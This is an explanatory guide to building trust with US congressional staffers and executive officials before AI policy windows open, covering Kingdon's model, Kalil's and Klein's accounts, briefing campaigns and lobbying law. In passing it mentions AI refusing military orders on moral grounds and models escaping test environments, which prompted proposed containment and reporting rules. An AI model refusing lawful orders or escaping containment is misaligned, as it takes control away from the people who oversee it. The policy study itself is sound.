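# Building trust with Washington staffers and officials before AI policy windows open

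## Who shapes AI policy in Washington, and why trust is said to matter

US policy on artificial intelligence (AI) comes mainly from Congress, which writes laws and sets the federal budget, and from the executive branch, which carries out those laws and makes many rules and spending decisions of its own. Staffers and officials who are little known to the public do much of this work. Staffers work for members of Congress or congressional committees. Officials work in the executive branch as career civil servants or political appointees.

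People who have worked in or near government often advise outsiders to get to know the few staffers and officials who handle their issue, be useful to them, and start well before a crisis or deadline forces a decision. On this view, published reports matter less than being someone whose calls those staffers and officials return. This is an insider strategy, which means working privately and cooperatively with the people who decide. An outsider strategy applies public pressure through campaigns, protests, the press and constituents. The case for the insider advice depends on who does the work in Washington and how those people decide whom to believe.

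### Staff in Congress

Each member of Congress has a personal office. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from a career-advice nonprofit, likens these offices to 535 small businesses, each with its own priorities and habits. Outsiders most often meet a legislative assistant, who covers a set of issues for the member. The legislative director ranks above the assistants. According to the Gerontological Society of America's *Congressional Staff*, a short primer for advocates, the director follows the legislative schedule and advises on the pros and cons of particular issues. The chief of staff reports directly to the member, runs the office and judges how a proposal would play politically.

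These people decide which meetings to take and what advice reaches the member, and they work with Congress's lawyers on the wording of bills, though they can't vote or introduce bills themselves. Many are young. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* describes short career ladders that let staff take on substantial responsibilities quickly, and 80,000 Hours estimates that a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years.

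Committee staff work for the committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, or for the ranking member, who leads the minority side. According to the College of American Pathologists' *Guide to Congressional Staff and Roles*, they tend to be experts in their committee's subject, whereas staff in personal offices cover many subjects. Almost every bill has to go through a committee, which "marks up" the text (debates and amends it) and then sends it on or lets it drop. The chair largely controls which bills get a markup. Few bills pass on their own, so most proposals need a place in a large bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defense authorization. The committees that write those bills therefore have extra influence.

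80,000 Hours therefore suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the Senate usually matters more than the House, committees more than personal offices, and the majority more than the minority. But Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that Congress is less committee-centred than it was in the 1990s. An advocate's time may be better spent on a member who is interested in AI but chairs no committee than on a chair who isn't interested.

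### Officials in the executive branch

The Executive Office of the President, often called "the White House", has about 2,000 staff and helps the president oversee an executive branch of roughly three million people. It cannot pass laws, but it can draft executive orders, propose a budget and push agencies toward the president's priorities, sometimes within hours. The agencies hold most of the money and write the detailed rules. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security in the Commerce Department decides which advanced chips American firms may sell abroad and to whom, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads the government's testing of AI models.

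About 4,000 political appointees work across the executive branch. They set direction and usually leave when the presidency changes party, if not sooner. Tom Kalil, who spent 16 years working on science and technology in the Clinton and Obama White Houses, told Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government*, that civil servants implement policy, remember what earlier administrations tried, and will still be there after the appointees go. Kalil also found that some agencies took a signed executive order seriously, while others did the minimum they thought they could get away with. An outsider who knows only appointees therefore has contacts who can move fast but will lose their influence when they leave office.

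Junior staff can have considerable influence on policy. Matheny (2017), speaking as director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, described fairly junior employees at the White House budget office influencing multi-billion-dollar decisions, and said much the same of staffers on the congressional committees that approve spending. Matheny reasoned that a 10% chance of affecting a $10 billion decision has an expected value of $1 billion, though the 10% was an illustration, not a measurement. Matheny was also urging the audience to take government jobs, and did not discuss how outsiders might win the trust of people who already hold them. The talk suggests only that the person worth knowing may be several levels below the official who signs the decision.

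### Policy windows

Why should any of this happen in advance? The usual answer comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* studied how issues reach the top of the federal agenda. Kingdon pictured three streams that flow through government more or less independently:

- Problems: conditions that policymakers have come to see as needing action, often because of a disaster, a change in some statistic or complaints about an existing program.
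- Policies: the proposals that experts, staffers, officials and advocates develop and argue over, whether or not anyone senior is paying attention.
- Politics: elections, changes of administration, the public mood and the pressure of organized groups, all of which affect whether decision-makers have a motive to act.

A policy window is a short period in which the three streams can come together. Someone recognizes a problem, a workable proposal exists, and the people in charge want to adopt it. If one is missing, attention moves on and little changes. A person who tries to join the streams is called a policy entrepreneur. In *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, Petridou, Sparf and colleagues quote Kingdon's definition of policy entrepreneurs as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas". These advocates may work inside or outside government.

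*Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) explains that attention shifts quickly from issue to issue, while a serious proposal for major change takes years or decades to mature. During that time, people propose the idea and others criticize and amend it, until enough of them can accept it. Kingdon called this process "softening up". It removes the proposal's impractical parts and gets the audience used to hearing it. Once the window opens, there is no time to do either. In Cairney's account, solutions exist before the problems they are attached to, which is the reverse of what newcomers to politics expect.

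Kalil's experience during the Ebola crisis is a small example of this sequence. He had been to a briefing on a program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to shorten the time between discovering a new pathogen and having a treatment for it. When the administration prepared an emergency funding request for Ebola, Kalil got money for the program added. By the time the outbreak made faster treatment urgent, the program already existed and an official knew about it.

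Kingdon's model has limits. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, cites work by Thomas Birkland which found that whether a crisis opens a window depends on such things as how clear its causes are and whether organized groups are ready to mobilize. Later scholars also separate the window in which an issue gets onto the agenda from the one in which a decision gets made, when party numbers and vetoes come into play, so an idea can reach the agenda and still not be adopted. Kingdon himself made modest claims about what individuals can do in federal politics, comparing entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for a big wave. Cairney reports that later studies found more room for individual influence, but mostly in smaller countries, regions and local governments, which offers limited encouragement to someone working on Congress. The model is also loose enough that a window is much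 easier to identify after a law has passed than to predict.

In the model, an acceptable proposal must exist in time. Trust is not strictly a requirement, so the claim that it matters needs a separate argument.

### The argument for trust

The argument that trust matters starts with workload. Legislative assistants cover many issues in little time. 80,000 Hours says weeks of 60 hours or more are common when Congress is in session, often with several urgent matters at once and limited guidance. White House staff are just as busy. Matheny, who has worked there, complained to the podcaster Jordan Schneider in *RAND's Matheny on the Science & Art of Public Policy* of a "tyranny of the immediate", in which someone has to prepare the president to meet an ambassador, however minor the country, while a more important problem waits.

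Congressional staffers also often lack technical expertise. Samuel Hammond, also of the Foundation for American Innovation, told Transformer in 2026 that staffers increasingly arrive saying their boss wants to do something on AI, with no further direction. In June of that year, two House members released a draft framework for frontier AI models that ran to nearly 270 pages. Few people in a personal office can judge whether the technical assumptions in such a document are sound. Congress once had its own Office of Technology Assessment to help, which produced some 750 reports over 23 years before Congress abolished it in the 1990s. A newer team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, has grown to more than 100 people, though Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls it "better than nothing".

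A person who must form a view but has no time and cannot check the claims will take a shortcut, such as asking someone who has been reliable before. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* observes that decision-makers often defer to agency employees and congressional staff. If those staff in turn defer to a few outsiders, an outsider's judgment can influence senior decision-makers. Reliability takes time to demonstrate, so this argument, like Kingdon's, concludes that the work should be done before the window opens.

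The early steps of this argument are hard to dispute. It is weaker later on, because showing that staff must rely on someone does not establish whom they will rely on. They can turn to party leaders, constituents or the congressional support agencies, and they also rely on AI companies. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million and Google $16.5 million on lobbying across all subjects, and Transformer describes company briefings filling gaps in expertise. The shortage of time and knowledge creates an opening for any trusted adviser, including those with a commercial stake in the outcome.

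### What Klein and Kalil report

Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist who has covered Congress for many years, told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that he expected AI legislation to follow a concrete failure, such as a death, an infrastructure outage or a huge scam. Klein said people then turn to existing ideas, and three things decide whose ideas they use. The ideas have to be available in enough detail to have survived criticism, they have to come from a source people trust, and the people deciding need an existing relationship with that source. He said that on any given issue "it's like seven people end up mattering", and advised advocates to find out who those people are and whom they listen to. Klein was struck by how many people who feared human extinction from AI had never heard of the members of Congress working on the issue.

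Seven is a figure of speech, and these are a reporter's impressions. The prediction about timing has also proved too narrow, at least for the states, since California in 2025 and New York in early 2026 enacted laws on frontier AI without waiting for a disaster. There is better support for Klein's warning that attention does not always lead to action, and that a heated, polarized issue can be harder to legislate on. Signé cites a 2024 study by Schiff which found that public attention to AI on social media led policymakers' attention when the public was discussing AI's economic side, but not when it was discussing AI's ethics. People whose concerns are not economic may therefore gain less from public interest alone than they hope.

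Klein called this pattern of long quiet and sudden change "punctuated equilibrium", the name of a theory by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. Their theory differs from Kingdon's in holding that an issue stays quiet because a settled group controls how people define it and who gets a say, and that change can come when new actors break in. If that is right, the seven people and their trusted advisers may be helping to keep a policy in place, and befriending them could be the wrong approach for someone who wants a large change.

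Kalil is more specific about where trust comes from. In 1993 Kalil was one of only a handful of people in the White House in touch with computer-networking researchers. DARPA had an internet connection at least 100 times faster than a dial-up modem, and after seeing what Mosaic, an early web browser, could do on it, Kalil went around showing colleagues. Years later, when Kalil argued that the government should invest in nanoscale science, colleagues reasoned that Kalil had been right about the internet and might be right again. The result was the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which by Kalil's figure has led to $23 billion of investment. Kalil told Wiblin and Harris of a similar "reservoir of goodwill" among scientists and technologists, who would take the next call seriously if they had enjoyed an earlier project.

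Kalil earned the hearing with a correct and useful judgment that colleagues could check for themselves. Access also helped. Kalil already worked in the building, so the story reveals little about how an outsider would get a hearing. Kalil's own habits as an official are better evidence for that. In deciding which scientists to believe, Kalil gave more weight to people who had consistently delivered and had no record of overhyping their work, and consulted several people to avoid depending on one charismatic advocate. An outsider dealing with such an official gains from being right and measured, and can expect the official to check with others. Kalil did not think relationships settle everything, and answered "both" when asked whether people or institutions and incentives matter more.

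### Do reports matter?

The strongest version of the insider view, that nobody reads reports, is partly true. A think tank employee told people considering policy careers that the think tank used reports mostly as excuses to get meetings, because policymakers rarely have time for long documents and learn the contents in briefings, which are private meetings where an outsider explains an issue. 80,000 Hours likewise says that the most effective think tanks go beyond publishing 50-page reports and build the trust that lets them get research to the right person at the right time.

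Cairney gives one reason a good report can fail even when someone reads it. More evidence reduces uncertainty about a problem people have already agreed on, but it does much less to resolve ambiguity, which is disagreement over what kind of problem it is. A staffer who sees AI as a matter of competition with China has little use for a careful study of chatbots and children. Once people settle on a way of seeing the issue, they ask for evidence that fits it. Conversation may work better before then, though Cairney's own example, tobacco control, involved public campaigning as well as expert networks.

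Klein puts great weight on relationships but also defends white papers. Klein told 80,000 Hours that a report with only seven readers can still matter if five of them are the congressional staffers working on the issue. Klein's example was *Jump-Starting America*, a book by the economists Jonathan Gruber and Simon Johnson. Few people have read it, but, as Klein understood it, the book played an important part in the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law subsidizing American chip manufacturing.

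In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Matheny, who had worked on the analysis for the controls at the White House before leaving to run the RAND Corporation, a research organization, told Schneider that the staff had been fortunate because the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and other think tanks had already done some of the analysis. He said that kind of thinking is very hard to do while working in the White House. The controls also needed the agreement of many department heads, so the research alone was not enough. But a meeting could not have replaced the research, because the staff would have had no finished analysis to use. Matheny had been CSET's founding director before entering the White House, so the episode doesn't show how much the analysis itself helped and how much it helped to have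 an official who already knew the people who wrote it.

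## How to become useful to staffers and officials

An outsider who wants a staffer or official to trust their judgment first has to meet that person, then needs a reason to stay in touch. Outsiders usually do this by offering useful help, such as a short memo or an introduction to an expert, and asking for little or nothing in return.

Two newcomers to this work have described it in detail. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* recounts about 50 to 70 meetings in May and June 2023. Orpheus, who wrote it under a pseudonym, was working at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, and had done little policy work before. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) describes meetings with UK parliamentarians for ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.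 García Martínez's follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, extends the account to February 2026. Both writers wanted the meetings to succeed and judged their own results, but they give numbers and admit mistakes.

### From a first email to a second meeting

An outsider can find the right people by starting from the decision they want someone to make. A change to the rules on chip exports, for instance, could come from the Bureau of Industry and Security or from Congress, where the Senate's banking committee handles export controls. Committee names can mislead newcomers. Booth, in *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, recalls working on AI for the banking committee's Democratic staff. Within an office, the right person is whoever is writing the document. Tom Kalil got so many lines into the president's speeches by finding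 the speechwriter and asking.

Most of Orpheus's meetings came from one mass email to technology staffers. The short email named CAIS, described it in a bullet point or two, and mentioned that Orpheus was preparing a response to a Commerce Department request for comments on AI accountability. Many staffers replied, though Orpheus doubts that an email on a less fashionable subject would have done as well. García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow, and writing to everyone worked better. Many agreed only after several reminders, and nobody objected to being reminded. Asking for a referral also helps. When Bertsimas, a vice provost at MIT, invited congressional staff to an AI seminar, he asked anyone who didn't cover the subject to forward the invitation to a colleague who did.

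The most valuable thing to learn in the meeting is what the office is already working on. PauseAI's *US Lobby Guide*, written for volunteers who want AI development paused, sets aside ten minutes for questions about topics such as the member's priorities this session and other movement the staffer has seen on the issue. Orpheus usually offered to take questions first, but most staffers preferred to hear a short introduction. They then asked about extinction, deepfakes, or how to regulate without losing to China. Members' interests vary just as much, so a visitor who can discuss only one risk will often have nothing to offer. At a 2026 gathering described in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, one member worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and another about AI refusing military orders on moral grounds.

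Halfway through, Orpheus learned to leave a printed page that explained CAIS and summarized its proposals. Orpheus also wished the full response to the Commerce Department, at 20-odd pages, had been much shorter. Staffers liked getting business cards. Many asked for legislative text, a proposal written as a bill or amendment that an office could edit, because they wanted to see how the licensing scheme Orpheus was describing would look as law. Orpheus had none to give them and would bring some next time.

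The page should also suggest something the reader can do. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" In Washington, that might be asking a question at a hearing or calling a colleague's office.

A staffer will eventually ask something the visitor can't answer. García Martínez recommends admitting it, and being open about how sure one is of everything else, because professional lobbyists all sound confident. "I don't know, but I'll find out by Thursday" is a good answer if the visitor follows up by then, and it gives them a natural reason to make contact again.

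Orpheus sent the finished response to everyone and wrote personally to those who had shown real interest. A minority kept sending questions, introduced colleagues or wanted to work on proposals together, and Orpheus thinks most of the trip's value came from them.

Later contacts shouldn't always include a request. García Martínez describes a short meeting in Parliament that was already running late when the MP offered to fetch coffee. García Martínez declined, but a colleague accepted, and the MP joined a long queue. The colleague later explained that visitors who have time only for their talking points look as if they want to make a sale and leave.

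### Making it easy to help, and giving away credit

Outsiders will eventually want a favour, and Kalil's rule is to make it easy to grant. He told Wiblin and Harris that people already have more to do than they have time for, so they rarely welcome someone who brings them another task. When he needed his boss to win over a member of the Cabinet, he offered to draft the email. His boss only had to read it, check that he agreed and press send, and generally said yes.

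The same approach works from outside. Someone who wants a committee to question an agency about its AI testing can send three questions, each with a sentence of background and a link to the evidence. The staffer can then use, rewrite or ignore each one. Asking the staffer to "look into AI testing" would leave them to find the evidence and write the questions themselves.

Kalil added that the helper has to know what the organization can easily do. DARPA ends its projects after about four years, so by his account roughly a quarter of its $3.5 billion budget becomes available for new work each year. It hires program managers who bring the ideas with them. An outsider who wants DARPA to work on engineered pathogens should therefore look for an excellent scientist willing to move to Washington and run the program. The National Science Foundation rarely closes a field to make room for another,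 so a new program there usually needs new money.

Kalil also held that people get more done by not taking credit. In Congress, a member needs achievements to show voters, and a staffer needs to bring the member good ideas, so an organization that announces it wrote the member's amendment takes credit from both. But keeping quiet makes fundraising harder, because donors want evidence of results. To get around this, the organization can ask the office what it is happy to have made public.

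### What the meetings produced

Staffers introduced Orpheus to two members of Congress, and some sent Orpheus drafts their offices were working on. About 10% of offices were considering introducing an AI bill or playing a central part in someone else's. Orpheus put only about four staffers in the most promising group, those who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to move legislation. Orpheus doesn't credit the trip with any law and thinks the main achievement was finding those allies.

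The timing helped because few offices had settled views on AI in 2023, and staffers were grateful to anyone who would explain what a large language model was. That opening has since narrowed. Orpheus later advised spending less time on the general importance of AI and more on specific dangers, legislative text and memos with a particular request for a particular agency. By September 2026, some members of Congress were already convinced that the matter was urgent, as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* after people at Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity.

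ControlAI ran a larger and more public campaign. García Martínez briefed over 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, and one in three agreed to back a statement that mentioned the risk of extinction. By February 2026 the total had reached 140 introductory briefings, and more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) puts the success rate at about one in two. The pitch may have improved, but it was also easier to join other signatories than to go first, and García Martínez says that once 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues and more constituents wrote to their MPs.

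The campaign has also progressed to proposed legislation. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, 11 MPs from three parties sponsored an amendment that would treat superintelligence as a national security threat. The House of Commons had not yet considered the amendment when that assessment appeared.

Writing to strangers, following up, asking for introductions and explaining things without jargon should work in Washington too. But the audience is different, because an outsider in Congress will mostly meet staff, and only 14 of the 140 briefings were for staff alone. García Martínez found staff more candid than their bosses and quicker to say what they hadn't understood, which made those meetings the best place to test an argument. A signature is also a much smaller commitment than moving a bill through committee.

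ControlAI began briefing Congress in mid-2025. Andrea counted more than 90 congressional offices briefed by March 2026, and ControlAI now says it has briefed over 100 members and staff. It combines this insider work with an outsider strategy, having helped people send more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials. ControlAI's advertisement for one of its first American jobs describes a day of emailing dozens of staffers in the morning, supporting a briefing over lunch, visiting offices in the afternoon and improving the materials in the evening. The number of offices that later came back with a question would be better evidence of usefulness than the number of briefings, which measures effort.

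In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The ban closely matches what ControlAI had been asking for, but that doesn't show its briefings led to the bill. AI company employees were publicly calling for action at the same time, and several endorsed the bill.

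### The bazooka, the assistant and the advisor

In 2026, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), described three ways of approaching a policymaker. In the first, the "bazooka", the visitor delivers an urgent message without much thought for what the policymaker needs. In the second, the useful assistant listens, finds out what the policymaker is working on that month and helps with it, even if it isn't the visitor's main concern. After weeks or months of this, the policymaker may call with a question closer to that concern. By then the assistant has become a trusted advisor, the third approach, and can speak more frankly.

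Segerie thinks the bazooka is acceptable in a legislature, where there are hundreds of members and one bad meeting does little harm. In an executive branch, perhaps three or four people matter on an issue and they all know one another, so a bad impression spreads. About 70% of CeSIA's work is private memos and letters to a single policymaker. When CeSIA helped with a set of reporting questions for AI companies under the Hiroshima AI Process, an international effort the G7 began, it got a question on whistleblower protection added. The request was small and fitted a document the officials already had to produce.

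Segerie's experience is mainly in France and Europe, and he says he has none in the United States. France concentrates power in the executive, and much of its AI law comes from the European Union. Congress is more independent, so the legislature deserves more of an outsider's time in Washington than in Paris. But only a few committee staffers may handle a given bill, and they resemble Segerie's small group of officials. A direct pitch is a reasonable risk with a personal office that has never considered the issue. With those committee staffers, or with the officials who run a program, it is safer to begin as an assistant, though Segerie acknowledges that an assistant can become too accommodating.

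### Legal limits

Gift rules limit even small courtesies. House and Senate rules let members and staff accept gifts worth less than $50 each, and less than $100 a year in total from one source. This doesn't cover gifts from registered lobbyists or organizations that employ them, though such organizations can still provide informational materials. Executive-branch officials can generally accept gifts worth up to $20 on one occasion and $50 a year from one source. A one-page memo is therefore fine, but a lunch may not be, and it's simplest for everyone to buy their own coffee. Congressional staff need approval from their chamber's ethics committee before an outside group pays for them to travel to a seminar.

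Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a person counts as a lobbyist for an employer or client after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least 20% of their time for that employer or client on lobbying over three months. Time spent preparing counts toward the 20%. An organization with a lobbyist on staff must register if its lobbying costs exceed $16,000 in a quarter, and a lobbying firm must register if a client pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter. These dollar thresholds took effect in January 2025 and change every four years.

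Tax law sets separate lobbying limits for 501(c)(3) charities. By default, lobbying can't be a "substantial part" of what they do, and the law gives no exact figure. Most can instead choose a spending limit under section 501(h), which allows 20% of the first $500,000 they spend on their charitable purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000, and 5% of the rest, with a total cap of $1 million a year. A charity that spends $2 million on those purposes could put $250,000 into lobbying, and no more than a quarter of that could go to urging the public to contact legislators. Lobbying here means trying to influence specific legislation, so explaining how AI models work or commenting on an agency's proposed rule doesn't count.

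Both laws exempt some answers to requests for help, but on different terms. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a written answer to a staffer's request for specific information isn't a lobbying contact, even if the staffer asked by phone. The tax exception for technical advice is narrower. The request must be in writing and come from a committee or other governmental body as a whole, and the answer must be available to all its members. A letter on behalf of a committee qualifies, but an email from one member's legislative assistant doesn't. A charity that often gets such emails should record the time it spends answering them and ask a lawyer which answers count as lobbying.

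### An illustrative year

Suppose a researcher at a think tank wants Congress to improve the government's testing of advanced AI models and has part of a year to work on it. Every number in this table is an assumption.

| Months | Work | Assumed contacts | Assumed hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Identify the committees, agencies and people; write one page; send short emails and two reminders | 40 people emailed | 40 |
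| 3–5 | Hold first meetings | 20 people, half of those emailed | 100 (5 per meeting) |
| 6–9 | Answer questions and send short memos | 8 people, two items each | 96 (6 per item) |
| 10–12 | Stay in touch, mostly without asking for anything | 4 people, three contacts each | 48 (4 per contact) |

In a hypothetical example, a researcher first meets a committee staffer in month three, and the staffer asks which agencies already test AI models. The researcher isn't sure about one of them, checks, and sends a half-page answer the next day. In month seven, the staffer is preparing a hearing, and the researcher offers three questions for witnesses. In month eleven, the staffer writes unprompted to ask whether a definition in another office's bill makes technical sense. The researcher hasn't changed any policy yet, but a staffer who handles the issue now asks for their opinion.

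Orpheus found about four promising staffers in 50 to 70 meetings, or 6% to 8%. At that rate, this researcher might expect one or two such relationships from 20 first meetings. This is a rough guide, since Orpheus was counting people worried about extinction and was working at an unusually favourable time. If only a quarter of those emailed agreed to meet, the expected number would fall below one. A small organization could therefore spend the assumed 284 hours, about seven full weeks, and still have no such relationship after a year. Staff turnover could also undo some of the work. When a contact leaves, the researcher should ask for an introduction to the successor and keep in touch with the person who left.

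### Signs that it isn't working

A pleasant meeting is weak evidence of success. Being polite is part of a staffer's job, and Orpheus points out that none would tell a visitor they had wasted everyone's time. Questions are a better sign, especially about details or about how the idea would affect the member's own plans. García Martínez also watched for someone writing something down. A staffer who listens for half an hour, thanks the visitor and asks nothing has probably decided that the subject is someone else's responsibility.

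If a staffer doesn't get back in touch after a first meeting, the researcher's work may not have been useful, or the staffer may just have too much email. A second email with something new in it is worth sending. But if most of 20 first meetings lead nowhere, the researcher has probably picked the wrong offices or is offering something those offices can't use. Blunt feedback from a friendly staffer will then help more than another ten meetings.

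Overclaiming is harder to spot because it often works at first. A frightening statistic or a confident forecast holds people's attention, but it causes trouble later if the staffer repeats it to the member and someone from a company or another office shows that it's wrong. The staffer may never complain, and may simply ask someone else next time. It is safest to correct an error as soon as one finds it, before the member uses it in public.

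Hidden aims do the most damage when staffers discover them, because earlier help then looks like a trick. Suppose an adviser spends a year on modest proposals for transparency, and the staffer then finds an article in which the adviser calls for a ban on advanced AI. Even if all the help was good, the staffer will wonder what else the adviser left out. Orpheus mentioned loss of control over AI only as one item in a longer list of dangers, and later regretted not giving it more weight. García Martínez's rule is to tell every audience the same thing. Staffers and MPs had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians signed one. This suggests that advocates may overestimate the harm of being candid, though a Republican committee staffer might react to the word differently than British legislators did. It is usually enough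 to say in one sentence at the first meeting what the organization ultimately wants and who funds it.

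## What to do when a policy window opens

A staffer who trusts an outsider can use that person's help only when there is something to decide. Usually this means somebody is on a deadline to write a document, such as a budget request, an amendment or an executive order. An outsider who hears about it has to find the writer, offer wording they can use, help them answer objections, and keep working after the document is signed. Tom Kalil did much of this in one weekend during the 2014 Ebola outbreak.

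### The Ebola request

Kalil was then at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and infectious disease wasn't his main subject. Before the outbreak, he had attended briefings on several DARPA programs, including one for treating new pathogens sooner. Its manager, Dan Wattendorf, wanted to cut the wait for a drug from years to months. Kalil told Wiblin and Harris that the method was to find the antibodies of someone who had survived the infection, then make genetic material that carries the instructions for those antibodies. He thought the idea sounded good but did nothing more about it.

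Then the White House began preparing an emergency supplemental, a request to Congress for money outside the normal budget. The fullest account of what followed is in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Tom Kalil on Institutions for Innovation (with Matt Clancy)*. Kalil called Wattendorf to ask whether the program could use more money, and DARPA's leaders said yes. On a Friday afternoon, Kalil went to the Office of Management and Budget, which was assembling the request. It had already sent the idea to the agencies, and every one of them opposed it. If Kalil could get them all to agree by Monday, the money would go into the request. He and Wattendorf called the agencies, which kept passing them down to more technical staff, and they eventually persuaded those staff.

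Kalil already knew about the program, how emergency requests work and which office controlled this one. The crisis brought new money, a reason to spend it and a deadline that forced the agencies to answer, but it didn't make them agree. Kalil remembers that people at the National Institutes of Health were very skeptical, and nobody had reduced that skepticism in advance. Having Wattendorf on the phone to answer technical questions probably mattered a great deal.

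This account comes from Kalil, and it covers what the president requested, not what Congress funded. Kalil also credits Wattendorf with funding the drug company Moderna to work on infectious disease when it would otherwise have chosen cancer. DARPA made that award in 2013, so it didn't result from the weekend's phone calls.

Both men worked for the government. In Clearer Thinking's *Becoming a policy entrepreneur (with Tom Kalil)* (2023), Kalil said that outsiders can do a lot, but only with a partner on the inside. An outside researcher can come closest to Wattendorf's position by having explained the idea to the right official months earlier and being free to take calls all weekend.

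### Is the request ready?

Visitors to Kalil's White House office often told him that what they worked on was extremely important. He would grant the point and ask what they wanted him to do. "You should make it a priority," they would say. When he asked what that would involve, many had no answer.

He therefore gave them a thought experiment. You are in the Oval Office, and the president offers to call anyone on the planet, or several people at once. The president can give orders to an agency head but can only challenge a university president or a foundation to act. Whom should the president call, and what should the president ask them to do?

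An official can see at once whether a request is feasible if it names a person, an action and a date. "Take loss of control over AI seriously" names none of these. A better request might be for the Secretary of Commerce to publish, within 90 days, a standard form on which companies report any model that gets out of its test environment.

If the request requires several people to act, Kalil would also want to know why each of them would agree and who should ask them. Someone may be willing but held back by a rule or a lack of money that another coalition member could fix.

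His other test is who "owns the paper", meaning who controls the document. For the Ebola money, that was the budget office. In Congress the owner changes as a bill moves, so an amendment sent to a previous owner may have no effect. The owner is usually an assistant in the sponsor's office at first, then committee staff before a markup, and later the leadership's staff if the text is going into a larger bill.

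The wording has to suit the person who will use it. In the late 1990s, scientists told Kalil about molecular electronics with a storage density of 10<sup>15</sup> bits per cubic centimeter. He described this as storing the contents of the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, and used such examples to persuade colleagues and eventually President Clinton. For a bill, the equivalent is a page with the proposed text, a plain sentence on what it changes, and short answers to the objections the sponsor will hear from companies and other offices.

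### Telling a real window from a busy week

A dramatic event matters most when there is already a bill that lawmakers can change in response. In August 2026, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced AI, to include language on containing models. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam was also pushing for a markup in September. That left anyone with a workable legal definition of containment a few weeks to send it.

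Must-pass bills are more predictable. Senator Adam Schiff was considering using the defense authorization bill to limit AI in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to an Axios story that the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) republished in March. Congress takes up that bill every year, so an outsider can have an amendment ready before the committees start work.

Committee activity is a weaker sign that a policy window has opened. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). An outsider should ask the staffer what date a vote is planned for and who has agreed to schedule it.

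Officials can sometimes create their own deadlines. Kalil's team had a saying, "the schedule is your friend", because people finish things once a meeting with the president is on the calendar. The team also used White House science events as deadlines, asking companies and foundations beforehand what they would be ready to commit to at the event.

### After the signature

Kalil told Clearer Thinking that the longer he was in government, the more he saw that a signed bill or order was necessary but not enough. Policymakers tend to come from law, economics and campaigns, and few have run anything large. He began asking whether the government had people who could carry out an idea, and if it didn't, he either dropped the idea or tried to get those people hired. After engineers from companies such as Google and Amazon repaired HealthCare.gov, the health insurance website that had failed at its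 launch, President Obama asked why such people hadn't been there from the start.

After an AI testing law passes, the outsider can suggest candidates for the testing team, comment on the agency's draft rules and track its deadlines. The work is dull, and by then the press and most other advocates have moved on. But the staffer who wrote the law will still want to know whether it is working, since the member may have to defend it.

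### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Outside experts reportedly helped write President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the Commerce Department how they were training and protecting their most powerful models and share the results of safety tests. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for those trained mainly on biological sequence data.

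In December 2023, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation had played a key role in drafting the order, and linked RAND to these reporting requirements in particular. Politico cited a recording of an internal RAND meeting and an AI researcher who knew about the drafting. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had worked in the Biden White House the year before.

The criticism was about RAND's funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The foundation had given RAND more than $15 million that year, and the requirements resembled what it wanted from AI policy. RAND acknowledged contributing to the order and said that its job is to supply analysis to policymakers and that it has safeguards to keep its research independent.

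The reporting requirements, the grants and RAND's involvement are documented. It is an inference that RAND's work put the requirements in the order, and a further inference that the funder's preferences shaped RAND's advice. Fifteen AI companies had by then promised the White House that they would test their models and share information about risks, so the idea was not RAND's alone. RAND's reply doesn't answer all of the criticism, though. Its researchers may have given honest advice while a foundation's money helped decide which experts were available when officials wanted them. An outsider who named their funders at the first meeting should name them again when sending draft text, because the office may later have to answer questions about them.

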